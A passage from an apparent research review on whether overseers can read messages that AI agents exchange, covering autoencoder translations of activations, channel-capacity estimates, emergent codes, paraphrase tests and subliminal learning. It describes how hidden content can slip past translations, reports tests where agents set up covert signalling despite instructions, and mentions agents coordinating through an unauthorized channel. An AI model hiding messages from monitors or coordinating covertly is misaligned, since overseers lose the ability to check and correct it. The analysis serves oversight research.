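All these scores concern activations inside a single model. No published study appears to have applied the method to vectors that agents send each other. Liu notes that such messages are opaque without extra tools, and researchers have so far used tools other than this method. *HyLaT* (2026), which describes agents that exchange both text and vectors, reports which vectors the agents attended to and includes a plot in which messages from the same subject area clustered together. Zhang and Emu replaced messages and measured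 the effect on accuracy, but neither this nor *HyLaT*'s analysis produces a sentence that an overseer could read.

The autoencoder would need some adapting. In *StateBridge* (2026), a message is the final-layer hidden states of, for example, 64 tokens. At 500 tokens of gloss per vector, the overseer would have to read about 32,000 tokens for that message, though the glosses of neighbouring vectors would probably repeat each other. An autoencoder trained on a middle layer would also need training on the final one. The agents in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* send four vectors of 128 numbers each, which a separately trained encoder produces. These vectors aren't language model activations, so the verbalizer and reconstructor would need fresh training on them.

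An FVE measured on ordinary text also might not apply to messages between agents, which could be easier or harder to rebuild. The FVE is an average over the vectors tested, and in the training of the Claude autoencoders, about 95% of those vectors came from web-style text.

### Unexplained variance is not a number of bits

An FVE of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance is recovered, which is different from 70% of the information. Suppose the warehouse robots send two numbers. The first stands for the bin and has a variance of 99. The second is +1 if the battery is more than half full and −1 if it isn't, and has a variance of 1. The gloss gives only the bin, so a reconstructor gets the first number right and guesses 0 for the second. If we ignore the scaling to length 1, the FVE is 99/100, but the residue still contains 1 bit, which is whether the battery is more than half full.

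If the robots instead write the battery level as +10 or −10, the second number has a variance of 100 and the FVE falls to 99/199, about 0.5, but the residue is still 1 bit. FVE depends on how far apart the possible vectors are, while entropy depends on how many possibilities there are and how likely each one is. Agents that encoded information in small numerical differences could therefore leave a large residue even at an FVE of 0.99.

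Conversely, a gloss can convey information without improving the score. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vector that points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The gloss "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, so it conveys 1 of the 2 bits. But the reconstructor's best possible loss depends only on the average of the vectors that the gloss leaves open. Left and right average to zero, as all four directions do, so the reconstructor can do no better than before.

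Lek and colleagues propose a different exercise, in which the reconstructor gets the gloss and a noisy copy of the vector and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from a vector pointing either up or right, the gloss "horizontal" shows that the original pointed right.

Scaling every vector to length 1 also discards any information in its length. If an agent used a vector's length to convey something, the gloss would omit it and the FVE would be the same.

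Turning unexplained variance into bits requires a figure for noise, because the receiver can tell two vectors apart only if they differ by more than the noise blurs them. The following assumptions describe a sender with a great deal of freedom:

- The vector has 4,096 independent entries, each following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1. The gloss explains 70% of the variance of every entry.
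- The sender can set the unexplained part however it likes, as long as that part keeps a variance of 0.3 and the gloss stays the same.
- Every entry picks up independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² before the receiver reads it.
- The receiver can subtract the part that the gloss explains, and both agents use an ideal code spread over many messages.

Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise then gives the capacity in bits per message:

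C = (4,096 / 2) × log₂(1 + 0.3/σ²)

| Noise variance σ² | Capacity at FVE 0.7 | Capacity at FVE 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23,700 bits | 20,400 bits |
| 0.01 | 10,100 bits | 7,100 bits |
| 0.3 | 2,050 bits | 850 bits |
| 3 | 280 bits | 97 bits |

An FVE of 0.7 is compatible with both 280 bits and 23,700 bits. The formula has no upper limit as the noise approaches zero, and only the precision of the stored numbers would then set one. Software can copy a vector exactly, so the noise here mostly represents how small a difference can be and still affect what the receiver does, which FVE does not measure.

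A better translator also helps less than you would expect from its score. Raising the FVE from 0.7 to 0.9 removes two-thirds of the unexplained variance but, at a noise variance of 0.01, only 30% of the capacity. At that noise level, the FVE would have to reach about 0.996 to bring the capacity below 1,000 bits.

Real activations don't fit the first assumption. If an activation's n entries were independent Gaussians of equal variance, a gloss would need at least (n/2) × log₂(1/0.3) bits to reach an FVE of 0.7. Activations of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, so a gloss would need at least 3,110 bits. Researchers trained an autoencoder on that model with glosses of at most 150 tokens. The model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so each token can hold at most 17.2 bits and the whole gloss at most 2,580. The autoencoder still reached an FVE of 0.70, so the entries must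 vary together, with a limited number of patterns accounting for much of the variance.

This probably lowers the capacity too. When noise is equal in every direction, a given total of unexplained variance gives the largest capacity if it is spread evenly. If the same total were confined to a tenth of the directions, the capacity at a noise variance of 0.01 would drop from 10,100 bits to about 1,700.

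The assumption that the sender can set the unexplained part freely is even more doubtful, because a model computes its hidden states from its text. The earlier limit of 1,500 bits for 100 tokens is far below 10,100 bits. The higher figure would apply to a sender designed or trained to fill the vector, not to an ordinary model that passes on its activations.

### Is there a code in the wording?

So far we have counted the gloss as content that the overseer receives. But the verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together, and their score is the same whether the reconstructor relies on the meaning of the words or on patterns of phrasing that the pair developed in training. If it relies on phrasing, part of the FVE would come from information in the English text that no human reader would notice.

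Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw an extreme version of this in early experiments without the warm start, where the text in some runs became garbled while the FVE went up. They think even a warm-started autoencoder would probably end up using an unreadable code with enough training, though none of their later runs did.

To look for milder versions, they paraphrased the glosses, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, keeping the meaning the same. The reconstructor then worked from the altered text. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow over the course of training. If the pair had relied heavily on particular words or on the order of the points, these changes should have lowered the FVE much more.

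Two other edits lowered the FVE substantially. One cut the gloss to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. The researchers regard both losses as expected, since the edits delete information. That is plainly right for the shortened gloss, but it is a little odd that the reconstructor did worse without the contradictory claims, since they can't all be true.

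Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the exercise on Qwen2.5-7B with a different measure. Damage is 0 if the rebuilt vector stays where it was, and 1 if it moves as far as it would with a gloss of some other conversation. Over 60 conversations, a paraphrase by an outside model typically caused damage of 0.021, while putting the same words in random order caused damage of 0.152. Denamganaï concludes that any private convention concerns word order more than word choice, but shuffling also removes much of the text's ordinary meaning, so the comparison doesn't settle that. About 5% of the paraphrases caused damage above 0.25, and nothing in their text distinguished them from the harmless ones.

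An experiment with the rabbit gloss gives more direct evidence that the words keep their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They rebuilt a vector from each version of the gloss and added the difference between the two to Claude's activation at the end of the first line. When the added difference was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines came out strange, but the reconstructor had evidently interpreted "mouse" in its usual sense.

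None of the rewriting tests would catch a code that relies on what a message says rather than how it is worded. If two agents use a particular false statement whenever a particular kind of text comes up, a good paraphrase or French translation preserves that statement.

### False descriptions that work almost as well

A 2026 robustness study by the team that trained the 150-token autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B tested how much the result depends on Claude's guesses during the warm start. The study used Anthropic's published training code and changed little except those guesses.

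In one experiment, the researchers added a sentence to every guess calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, then dropped it completely within the first 12% of the reinforcement stage. The sentence was the same for every vector, so it used up tokens without helping the reconstructor. Praise of Carthage spread through the descriptions took a little longer to disappear, but after 200 of the 780 steps, fewer than 1% of the glosses mentioned the city.

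Falsehoods survived much better. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to replace its guesses with related nonsense in which every statement was false. For an advertisement about a Latin American textile craft, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers also trained a normal autoencoder for comparison, and another Claude model then judged the claims in the glosses of 1,000 passages that neither autoencoder had trained on.

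| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim is "plausible" if it is true of the text the model was reading, whatever the model was computing. By that standard, 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible, yet it rebuilt vectors almost as well as the first. Training removed what didn't help rebuild the vector, so the false claims evidently did help.

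The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that a few true details may be enough to produce the score. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to say only false things, and earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a gloss, which is about the last token, affects the score far more than the rest. An autoencoder they trained on final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. If this is the main reason, most of the score comes from naming the last word and guessing what follows it, which an overseer with a copy of the sender's text could do without any vector.

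The alternative is that the falsehoods form a pattern. Claude's inventions vary with the text, so the reconstructor could learn which kind goes with which kind of passage. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from seemingly unrelated data. Both explanations could be true, and the study doesn't show how much each contributes. A pattern would be worse for an overseer, because a literal reading would then mislead, as it did with the captions about blue and black shirts.

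The study has limits. It covers one small and fairly old model, and used a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. No developer would start from deliberately false descriptions. Even the normal autoencoder made implausible claims more than nine times out of ten. According to the researchers, Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. Its claims were plausible 64% of the time when they concerned the theme of a text, 28% for named people and things, and 24% for other details.

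Ordinary warm starts don't prevent the problem. Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders on three open models in the standard way and checked each claim against the text. An index that combined unsupported claims with faults in the writing rose along with the FVE. In the four versions that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of the claims lacked support in the text or contradicted it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found instead that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training on Claude models. The two studies used different models and judges, so it isn't clear which pattern is typical.

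One test passage gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of Jonn Hart, which is a stage name. The gloss gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead. A reader of the gloss would correctly gather that the text was about to give somebody's real name, but would get the name wrong. The last two invented names look a little like "Grizzell", which may be why they helped the reconstructor.

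Glosses like this one still contain much information. Lek and colleagues gave the glosses and ten possible continuations to a judge that could not see the original text. With the released versions, the judge picked the right continuation at least 96% of the time.

### What a good score proves

A good score shows that the gloss contains enough information for the reconstructor to get close to the original vector. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this tests identification, not description. A library's shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its plot.

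Denamganaï has a short proof that no score can guarantee more. Take any verbalizer and reconstructor. Add a fixed rule σ that rewrites every gloss, for example by exchanging "approve" and "reject" wherever they occur, and let the reconstructor undo the rule before it reads. Writing AV for the verbalizer, the combined system computes

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The rebuilt vectors and the FVE are unchanged, but the overseer now reads "reject" whenever the verbalizer would have written "approve". So glosses could mislead their reader every time even with an FVE of 1, just as the translator that swapped aisles 1 and 2 lost no information. The proof shows only that this is possible. Real autoencoders start from ordinary English, and the mouse experiment suggests that at least some of their words keep their ordinary meanings. But those meanings come from the warm start, and the FVE would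 be no lower without them.

Measuring what readers learn from a gloss therefore requires a separate test. Denamganaï gave a judge model the gloss of a conversation and nine short accounts, only one of them true. In one version, the eight wrong accounts described other conversations. In the harder version, they were copies of the true account with one or two facts changed. The judge scores 0% if the right gloss helps it no more than the gloss of another conversation would, and 100% if it always ranks the true account first.

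| What the judge read | Other conversations | One or two facts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gloss from Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 12% |
| Gloss from Gemma-3-12B | 77% | 26% |
| The conversation itself | 95% | nearly 100% |

The judge could usually identify which conversation a gloss came from, but could infer little about what was true in that conversation. Similarly, a gloss of a message between agents might show that the agents are discussing an invoice but not whether they intend to pay it.

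A private code between verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't seem to be the reason. Denamganaï also used reconstructors as judges. On the harder test, Gemma's reconstructor did as well with Qwen's glosses as Qwen's own did. With Gemma's glosses, Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage of 12 percentage points, but this disappeared when Denamganaï reworded the true account. Both autoencoders did badly on the harder test in any case.

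Training itself seems to do little to make the individual facts in a gloss correct. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports an audit that reversed one claim at a time and measured how much worse the rebuilt vector became. Reversal made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of the important claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a given claim was true.

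People can still learn useful things from these glosses by reading them for recurring themes. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and set automated auditors to find it. When the auditors couldn't see the data that had implanted the motive, those with glosses succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. This is good evidence that glosses help generate leads. But an overseer of agents has a stricter requirement, that a message with an unusual instruction doesn't get an ordinary-looking gloss.

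Scores from an outside reader would be more relevant to that than FVE. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a model to recover the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions from the recovered text. The second model stays fixed, so it can't adapt to the translator's habits. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details than the best alternative. This kind of test can only cover the questions somebody thinks to ask, so it has part of the same problem as lists of states.

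Denamganaï also found that the vectors contained information the glosses left out, namely whether a hint had changed a model's answer. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway. The written exchange looks much the same in both cases, so Denamganaï told them apart by asking the same question without the hint.

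A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, could partly detect whether the hint had changed the answer from the activation just before that answer. Given one case where the hint had changed the answer and one where it hadn't, the probe would correctly pick out the first about 73% of the time for Qwen and between 76% and 87% of the time for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. Guessing would give 50%. Denamganaï chose that position because the probe did best there on Qwen, so Qwen's figure is probably a little high. None of the 465 glosses for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma at that position mentioned the hint. If one of these models had sent its activation to another agent, the receiver could have used a weighted sum to extract information that was missing from all of the overseer's glosses.

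## Do agents use the information that translation drops?

Denamganaï's probe extracted information that was missing from every gloss, but that doesn't show another agent would extract or act on it. To find that out, researchers have to watch what the receiver does. They have done this most thoroughly with learned codes, because they can replay a game thousands of times and change what the agents see or hear.

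### Symbols that worked on noise

Lazaridou and colleagues designed one such game in 2017. A Sender network and a Receiver network see the same two photographs of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The Sender knows which photograph is the target and sends one symbol to the Receiver, which has to pick the target. Each symbol might come to stand for a kind of object, and a translator that matched symbols to photographs would then produce glosses like "beaver" or "dog".

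Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested that guess. They rebuilt the game with 100 symbols and photographs of 463 kinds of object. They also rebuilt a harder version in which the Receiver sees different photographs of the same kinds of object, such as another beaver and another bayonet, so the symbol seemingly has to convey what kind of object the target is. In both versions, an image-recognition network turns each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, which the agents receive as input. After training, the researchers gave the agents lists of random numbers instead.

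| Training | Score on the same photographs | Score on different photographs | Score on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents saw the same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| The agents saw different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Noise contains no dogs or beavers, so the agents must have told two inputs apart without recognizing any object. An overseer who read one of those symbols as "dog" would have been wrong about what it conveyed.

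The researchers think the symbols compare the two inputs on some low-level property, such as brightness, though nobody knows which property it was. When they swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the Sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. This is weak evidence on its own, because a code with 100 equally common labels for individual pictures would also give two pictures different labels 99% of the time. But the researchers saw the same patterns with as few as two symbols. If those two symbols labelled individual pictures, about half of all pairs would share a label, so a comparison is a much more likely explanation.

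The agents' internal vectors support the same conclusion. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how closely two networks agree on which pictures are similar, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. In the version with shared photographs, successful Senders and Receivers scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the image-recognition network. Two photographs of avocados were far apart in the Sender's vectors, while a cabin in a field and a telephone were close together.

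The kind of object may still have affected the symbol. Agents trained on different photographs still scored 83% when the Receiver saw a different beaver. Their symbols must have tracked something that photographs of the same kind of object tend to share, even if it was only brown fur and dim light. The translation "beaver" could therefore be right more often than chance and still not describe what the Receiver was using.

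Later work suggests that the problem lies more in the game than in the agents. In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare (2021) had the Receiver pick the target from 128 photographs, and varied how the networks learned to process images. Messages tracked objects best when the image-recognition part had already been trained on photographs labelled by people. Without any labels, cropping, rotating and recolouring each agent's copy separately produced about as much object content. The two agents then never saw exactly the same picture, so they couldn't reliably compare brightness or texture. Giving the agents a second task, guessing the rotation of the Sender's picture, also helped. Adding noise to the Sender's picture mostly made the game harder.

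Developers who want translatable codes can therefore choose training that favours them. But a message with more object content may still contain other information, which a score for object content doesn't measure.

### Coordinating without a shared meaning

Two agents can also succeed while using the same signal to mean opposite things. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) placed two simple learning programs in separate simulated rooms and had them take turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees either red or green and sends a signal. The receiver then opens or closes a switch. One action is right for each colour, but neither agent knows which, and the sender never sees what the receiver did. The only things both agents observe are the signal and the reward.

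The researchers ran this 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs earned full reward. But in about 40% of the runs, the receiver almost never did what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal.

Suppose the right action is to open the switch for red and close it for green. Agent A sends "ba" for red, and agent B has learned to open the switch when it receives "ba". Agent B sends "ba" for green, and agent A has learned to close the switch when it receives "ba". Every round succeeds, although "ba" means red when A sends it and green when B sends it.

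This could badly mislead a translator that learns from records of both agents together. It would find "ba" with red half the time and green half the time, and so treat the signal as carrying no information about the colour. The belief-matching rule would then choose a phrase like "okay", even though every "ba" gives its receiver one full bit of information. Keeping separate records for each sender would solve the problem here, but it would require a separate dictionary for each agent.

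A third agent usually prevented the misunderstanding. If A and B both send to C, and C has only one response to "ba", then A and B have to use "ba" for the same colour. When all three agents interacted with each other, the receiver did what the sender would have done in 98% of rounds. When two of the three never interacted, the figure was about half, as it was for pairs. Misaligned pairs also adapted poorly to newcomers. After a third agent joined the pairs, average reward reached only 80% of the maximum, even with another 10,000 rounds of practice. In most of the runs that failed to recover, the original pair had misunderstood each other.

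These agents couldn't adapt their signals to a particular partner, but a language model can remember who it is talking to, so a third agent might not force it to use consistent signals. The experiment also shows that a covert channel doesn't require agents to understand the untranslated content in the same way. Each receiver only has to respond in a way that suits what the sender was reporting.

### As little as the task needs

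The noise result is less surprising given how little information the game requires. Choosing between two pictures takes one bit, whereas naming one of 463 kinds of object takes up to about 9. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues explain Bouchacourt and Baroni's finding along these lines in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2020), and their own experiments support the explanation.

In the main game, the Sender sees a number from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits to specify. The Receiver sees some of those bits and has to produce the whole number. The Sender can choose from 1,024 symbols, so it could always send the full number. But if the Receiver is missing 3 bits, messages with an entropy of 3 bits are enough.

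In the runs where agents learned the game, message entropy stayed close to this minimum. The entropy rose as the researchers hid more bits from the Receiver, even though the Sender's view never changed. The same happened in a second game, where agents sorted pairs of handwritten digits into 2 to 100 classes. Codes that began training with more entropy than the task needed lost most of the excess, and codes that began with too little gained some.

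A code this lean helps an overseer because messages contain little beyond what the task requires, but it also means that whatever the translator drops is probably something the Receiver needs. Suppose the Receiver lacks 4 bits of information, the messages have an entropy of 4.2 bits, and a fixed-rule translator produces glosses that convey 1 bit. The residue is then 3.2 bits. If the Receiver always gets the number right, it must be getting at least 3 bits from the residue, because the gloss can supply at most 1 of the 4 bits it lacks.

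This tendency depends on messages being separate symbols. When the researchers trained agents with messages closer to blends of symbols, entropy rose further above the minimum. Number vectors are even less like separate symbols, so the tendency may not hold for them.

The pattern didn't hold when the Receiver could see all 8 bits. The messages then didn't need to carry any information about the number, but they still contained a considerable amount. Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled the messages so that the Receiver saw the correct bits but got a message about a different number. Its accuracy barely changed. The Receiver was ignoring the messages, so nothing in training pushed the Sender to simplify them.

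An overseer who measured only the residue could draw the wrong conclusion in this case, because a translator that wrote "a number" for every message would leave out all of that information even though none of it mattered.

### Signalling and listening

This experiment separates what Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call *positive signalling* and *positive listening*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if receiving a message changes its behaviour. Most of the measures researchers were using at the time detected only positive signalling.

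In the paper's own experiment, two agents exchange messages and then each choose an action. Both can see the table of rewards, which changes at random every round. After training, an agent's messages gave a fair indication of its next action. In games where each agent had two possible actions, the mutual information between message and action averaged 0.202, which looks like an agent announcing its plans.

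The researchers then trained new pairs and replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so no message could influence the other agent during training or afterward. The mutual information was 0.198, almost the same as before. When they changed a message by hand in the ordinary games, the change had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

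The messages predicted the actions because the same layers of the network computed both. By the last layer, the network had grouped its inputs by the action the agent would take, and even an untrained message output reflected that grouping. When the researchers used a separate network for messages, the figure fell to 0.028. The other agent also had little reason to use the messages, because it could predict the sender's action about as well from the reward table.

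A translation of one of these messages, such as "I will take the first option", might be accurate even if the message influenced no other agent. The same caution applies to vectors from language models. A hidden state comes from the layers that also produce the model's answer, so it will tend to reflect much of what the model is doing, whether or not another agent reads it. Denamganaï's finding about hints is evidence of signalling in this sense, but it doesn't establish whether the receiving agents use the hints.

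Picture games largely avoid the problem because, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes, the agents can't succeed at them without a working code. Bouchacourt and Baroni's Receiver must have used the messages, or it would have scored 50% by chance. In richer tasks, where agents can also rely on other sources of help, researchers have to alter the messages to find out whether the agents use them.

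*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* reports an intervention of this kind on vectors. Two agents each got one of the two facts needed to answer an eight-option science question. The receiving agent answered 72.6% of questions correctly with no message and 80.8% with the right one. When the researchers substituted a message about a different question, accuracy dropped to 46.8%. This was much lower than with no message, so the receiver was clearly acting on the content.

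In a simpler task where agents looked up facts in a chain, the researchers changed one fact on the sender's side and kept everything else the receiver could see the same. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that followed from the new fact in 72.9%.

Zhang and Emu found almost the reverse: most of the benefit in their experiment remained when the vectors came from the wrong problem. The most likely reason for the difference is that each agent in *Hidden Messages* lacked half of the evidence, and the researchers had trained the channel to convey it. Kharitonov and colleagues' Receiver similarly relied on messages only when it lacked information.

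Nobody translated the vectors in the science-question experiment, so the experiment doesn't show whether a translation would have left out the content the receiver used. A swap test would check that directly.

### A model that reads its own writing

When agents write to each other in English, paraphrasing a message serves as a translation from English into English. If the agents were using information in the wording beyond its meaning, a paraphrase should remove much of that information.

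One informative test involves a model writing to itself. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step depends on the earlier ones. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, took 10,000 correct solutions to maths problems written by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Roger then trained two copies of the base model, which had not yet been trained to reason, one to imitate the original solutions and the other to imitate the paraphrases.

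The two copies scored almost the same on a standard set of maths problems. The written steps clearly helped, because a weaker base model did poorly when it learned to leave them out or to count from 1 to 3,000 instead. Evidently, the steps still helped after they were reworded.

In the discussion under the post, Roger roughly estimated that any hidden code in the wording could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, even if the paraphrases had disrupted only a fifth of it. Written reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points.

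There are several ways the test could have missed something:

- A paraphraser that always replaces one turn of phrase with the same alternative leaves the pattern intact, and the model could learn the new version. Roger would be very surprised if the paraphrases hadn't broken at least a fifth or so of any such pattern. When Roger paraphrased the solutions in separate pieces, which made the style less consistent, the results were slightly worse.
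- The model produced the paraphrased style by itself, with no paraphraser interrupting. A stricter test would rewrite each step while the model was still working. Roger tried an exploratory version of this and accuracy fell, but cutting the text into pieces seemed to lower accuracy anyway, so the cause isn't clear.
- A paraphrase preserves meaning. A code that depended on which statements the model made would survive, much as false descriptions still allowed an autoencoder to rebuild its vectors. Roger worries more about this possibility but guesses that current models do little of it.

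This result is mildly reassuring about messages between agents. Wording beyond the ordinary meaning contributed so little, even though the conditions in one respect favoured a private code, because the sender and the receiver were the same model and training had rewarded it for getting answers right. However, the model had nothing to hide in a maths problem, and the length limit was generous, whereas a code might be more useful when space is short. The result is also for only one model from 2025, and it doesn't carry over to number vectors or learned codes, which have no ordinary meaning for a model to rely on.

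### Preferences in lists of numbers

There is stronger evidence that language models can absorb information that no reader would find in a text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers and train a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but afterward it often names the owl as its favourite animal and brings up owls in answers to everyday questions.

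A fair translation of any one of these lists would be "some three-digit numbers", which would leave out everything about owls. The effect also seems to depend more on form than on meaning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data eliminated the effect.

Shuffling may not always be enough. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a teacher's 10,000 lists, then made up new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. The made-up lists produced 40% to 92% of the effect in small models from the Pythia family, and 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models. At least in Pythia, much of the signal lies in how often each number turns up across thousands of lists, so an overseer could read any single list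 in the original and find nothing wrong.

A variant called phantom transfer uses ordinary text. The teacher answers everyday instructions, and a filter designed to detect the preference removes any answer that hints at it. Students still pick up the preference. But Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often identify it by reading the filtered answers closely, so some of the signal is in the meaning of the text, where a careful overseer might find it.

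Cloud and colleagues found that a trait transferred through numbers only when the teacher and the student shared a base model. According to their theory, if the two start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's have moved, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. This isn't guaranteed if they start from different weights.

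Several later experiments had the same result. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. For instance, a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect from preferences to skills. A student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, though it stayed far below the teacher's 97.6%. A student from a different base model did not improve, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

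Tang and colleagues searched more thoroughly for exceptions and found some. They trained many students under many settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The table shows the median rise among the students they counted.

| Teacher and student (small Pythia models, except as stated) | Students above every control | Rise in the animal's probability |
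|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually slight. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues often got their strongest cross-model results after training the student for so long that its general command of language suffered, which a developer would probably notice.

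Passing on a preference and picking one up were also separate abilities. One version of Pythia, saved partway through its original training, influenced later versions more strongly than it influenced copies of itself. So even if one model doesn't influence another, the second might still influence the first.

Pairs of the same model no longer had a consistent advantage over mixed pairs when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next word, instead of from numbers the teacher wrote. Those probabilities contain far more information than a written word does. For example, they include the teacher's probability for "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not disappear.

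Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Developers often adapt a model with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest with add-ons of a middling size and vanished when they trained all of the weights. Feng and colleagues attribute this largely to the choice of settings. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the effect was strongest with the smallest add-ons. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, against 3% for a student without one. Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA goes too far, because training all of the weights also produced it when there was far more data, and Tang and colleagues produced it that way in a small Pythia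 model.

Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the trait often appears only when the student's prompt resembles the one it had in training. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with its usual opening instructions and in 12.9% with none, close to its starting rate of 8.9%. This finding matters more for oversight, because a check that uses a different prompt could easily miss the change.

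Subliminal learning shows that a model can pick up information from content that any sensible translation would drop, but it is a limited guide to messages between agents. The student changed because researchers trained it on thousands of messages, whereas an agent at work normally just reads what it receives, with its weights fixed. The teacher also passed on its preference unintentionally, as a by-product of generating numbers. And the amount of information is tiny. If the student ended up with one of 16 equally likely favourite animals, it would have learned 4 bits from 25,800 lists, which is far too slow for two agents to plan anything.

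The closest practical case is a developer who runs several copies of one model and later trains those copies on logs of their work. The copies would share a base model, and the logs would contain a large number of messages. Checking translations of those logs would not reveal what the copies might pick up from each other.

### Ability and spontaneous use

None of these experiments tested whether agents would pass on something they had been told to keep private. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some pairs of frontier agents could set up hidden signalling in tests that rewarded it, while other pairs largely failed.

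A high success rate in a test like this shows that agents have the ability, so an overseer can't count on them being incapable. The test doesn't measure how often agents would use that ability when nobody has arranged a reward for it.

Developers don't normally reward agents for leaking information, as the test does, so the test looks artificial. But they commonly train and instruct agents to complete a shared task, and if leaking forbidden information helps with that task, the agents have much the same incentive as in the test. The worry therefore seems realistic, though it rests on reasoning about incentives and not on observations of agents at work.

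Dineen and colleagues also mention a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents with separate tasks coordinated without authorization. The agents used a channel they were not supposed to have, which is a different problem from hiding content in messages that an overseer already reads.

The picture games are still the clearest case of agents spontaneously using content that a gloss would miss. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents could win by comparing low-level properties of the pictures, so in training they learned a code based on those properties, which English nouns would misdescribe. They had no overseer to deceive, but an overseer who read a message as "beaver" would still have been misled.

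No published experiment appears to have found language-model agents using the information that translation drops to coordinate during ordinary work, when they aren't rewarded for hidden signalling. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because a log of translated messages would look normal either way. Finding a case would require the original messages and a receiver to test them on.

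## How many hidden bits could the untranslated part carry?

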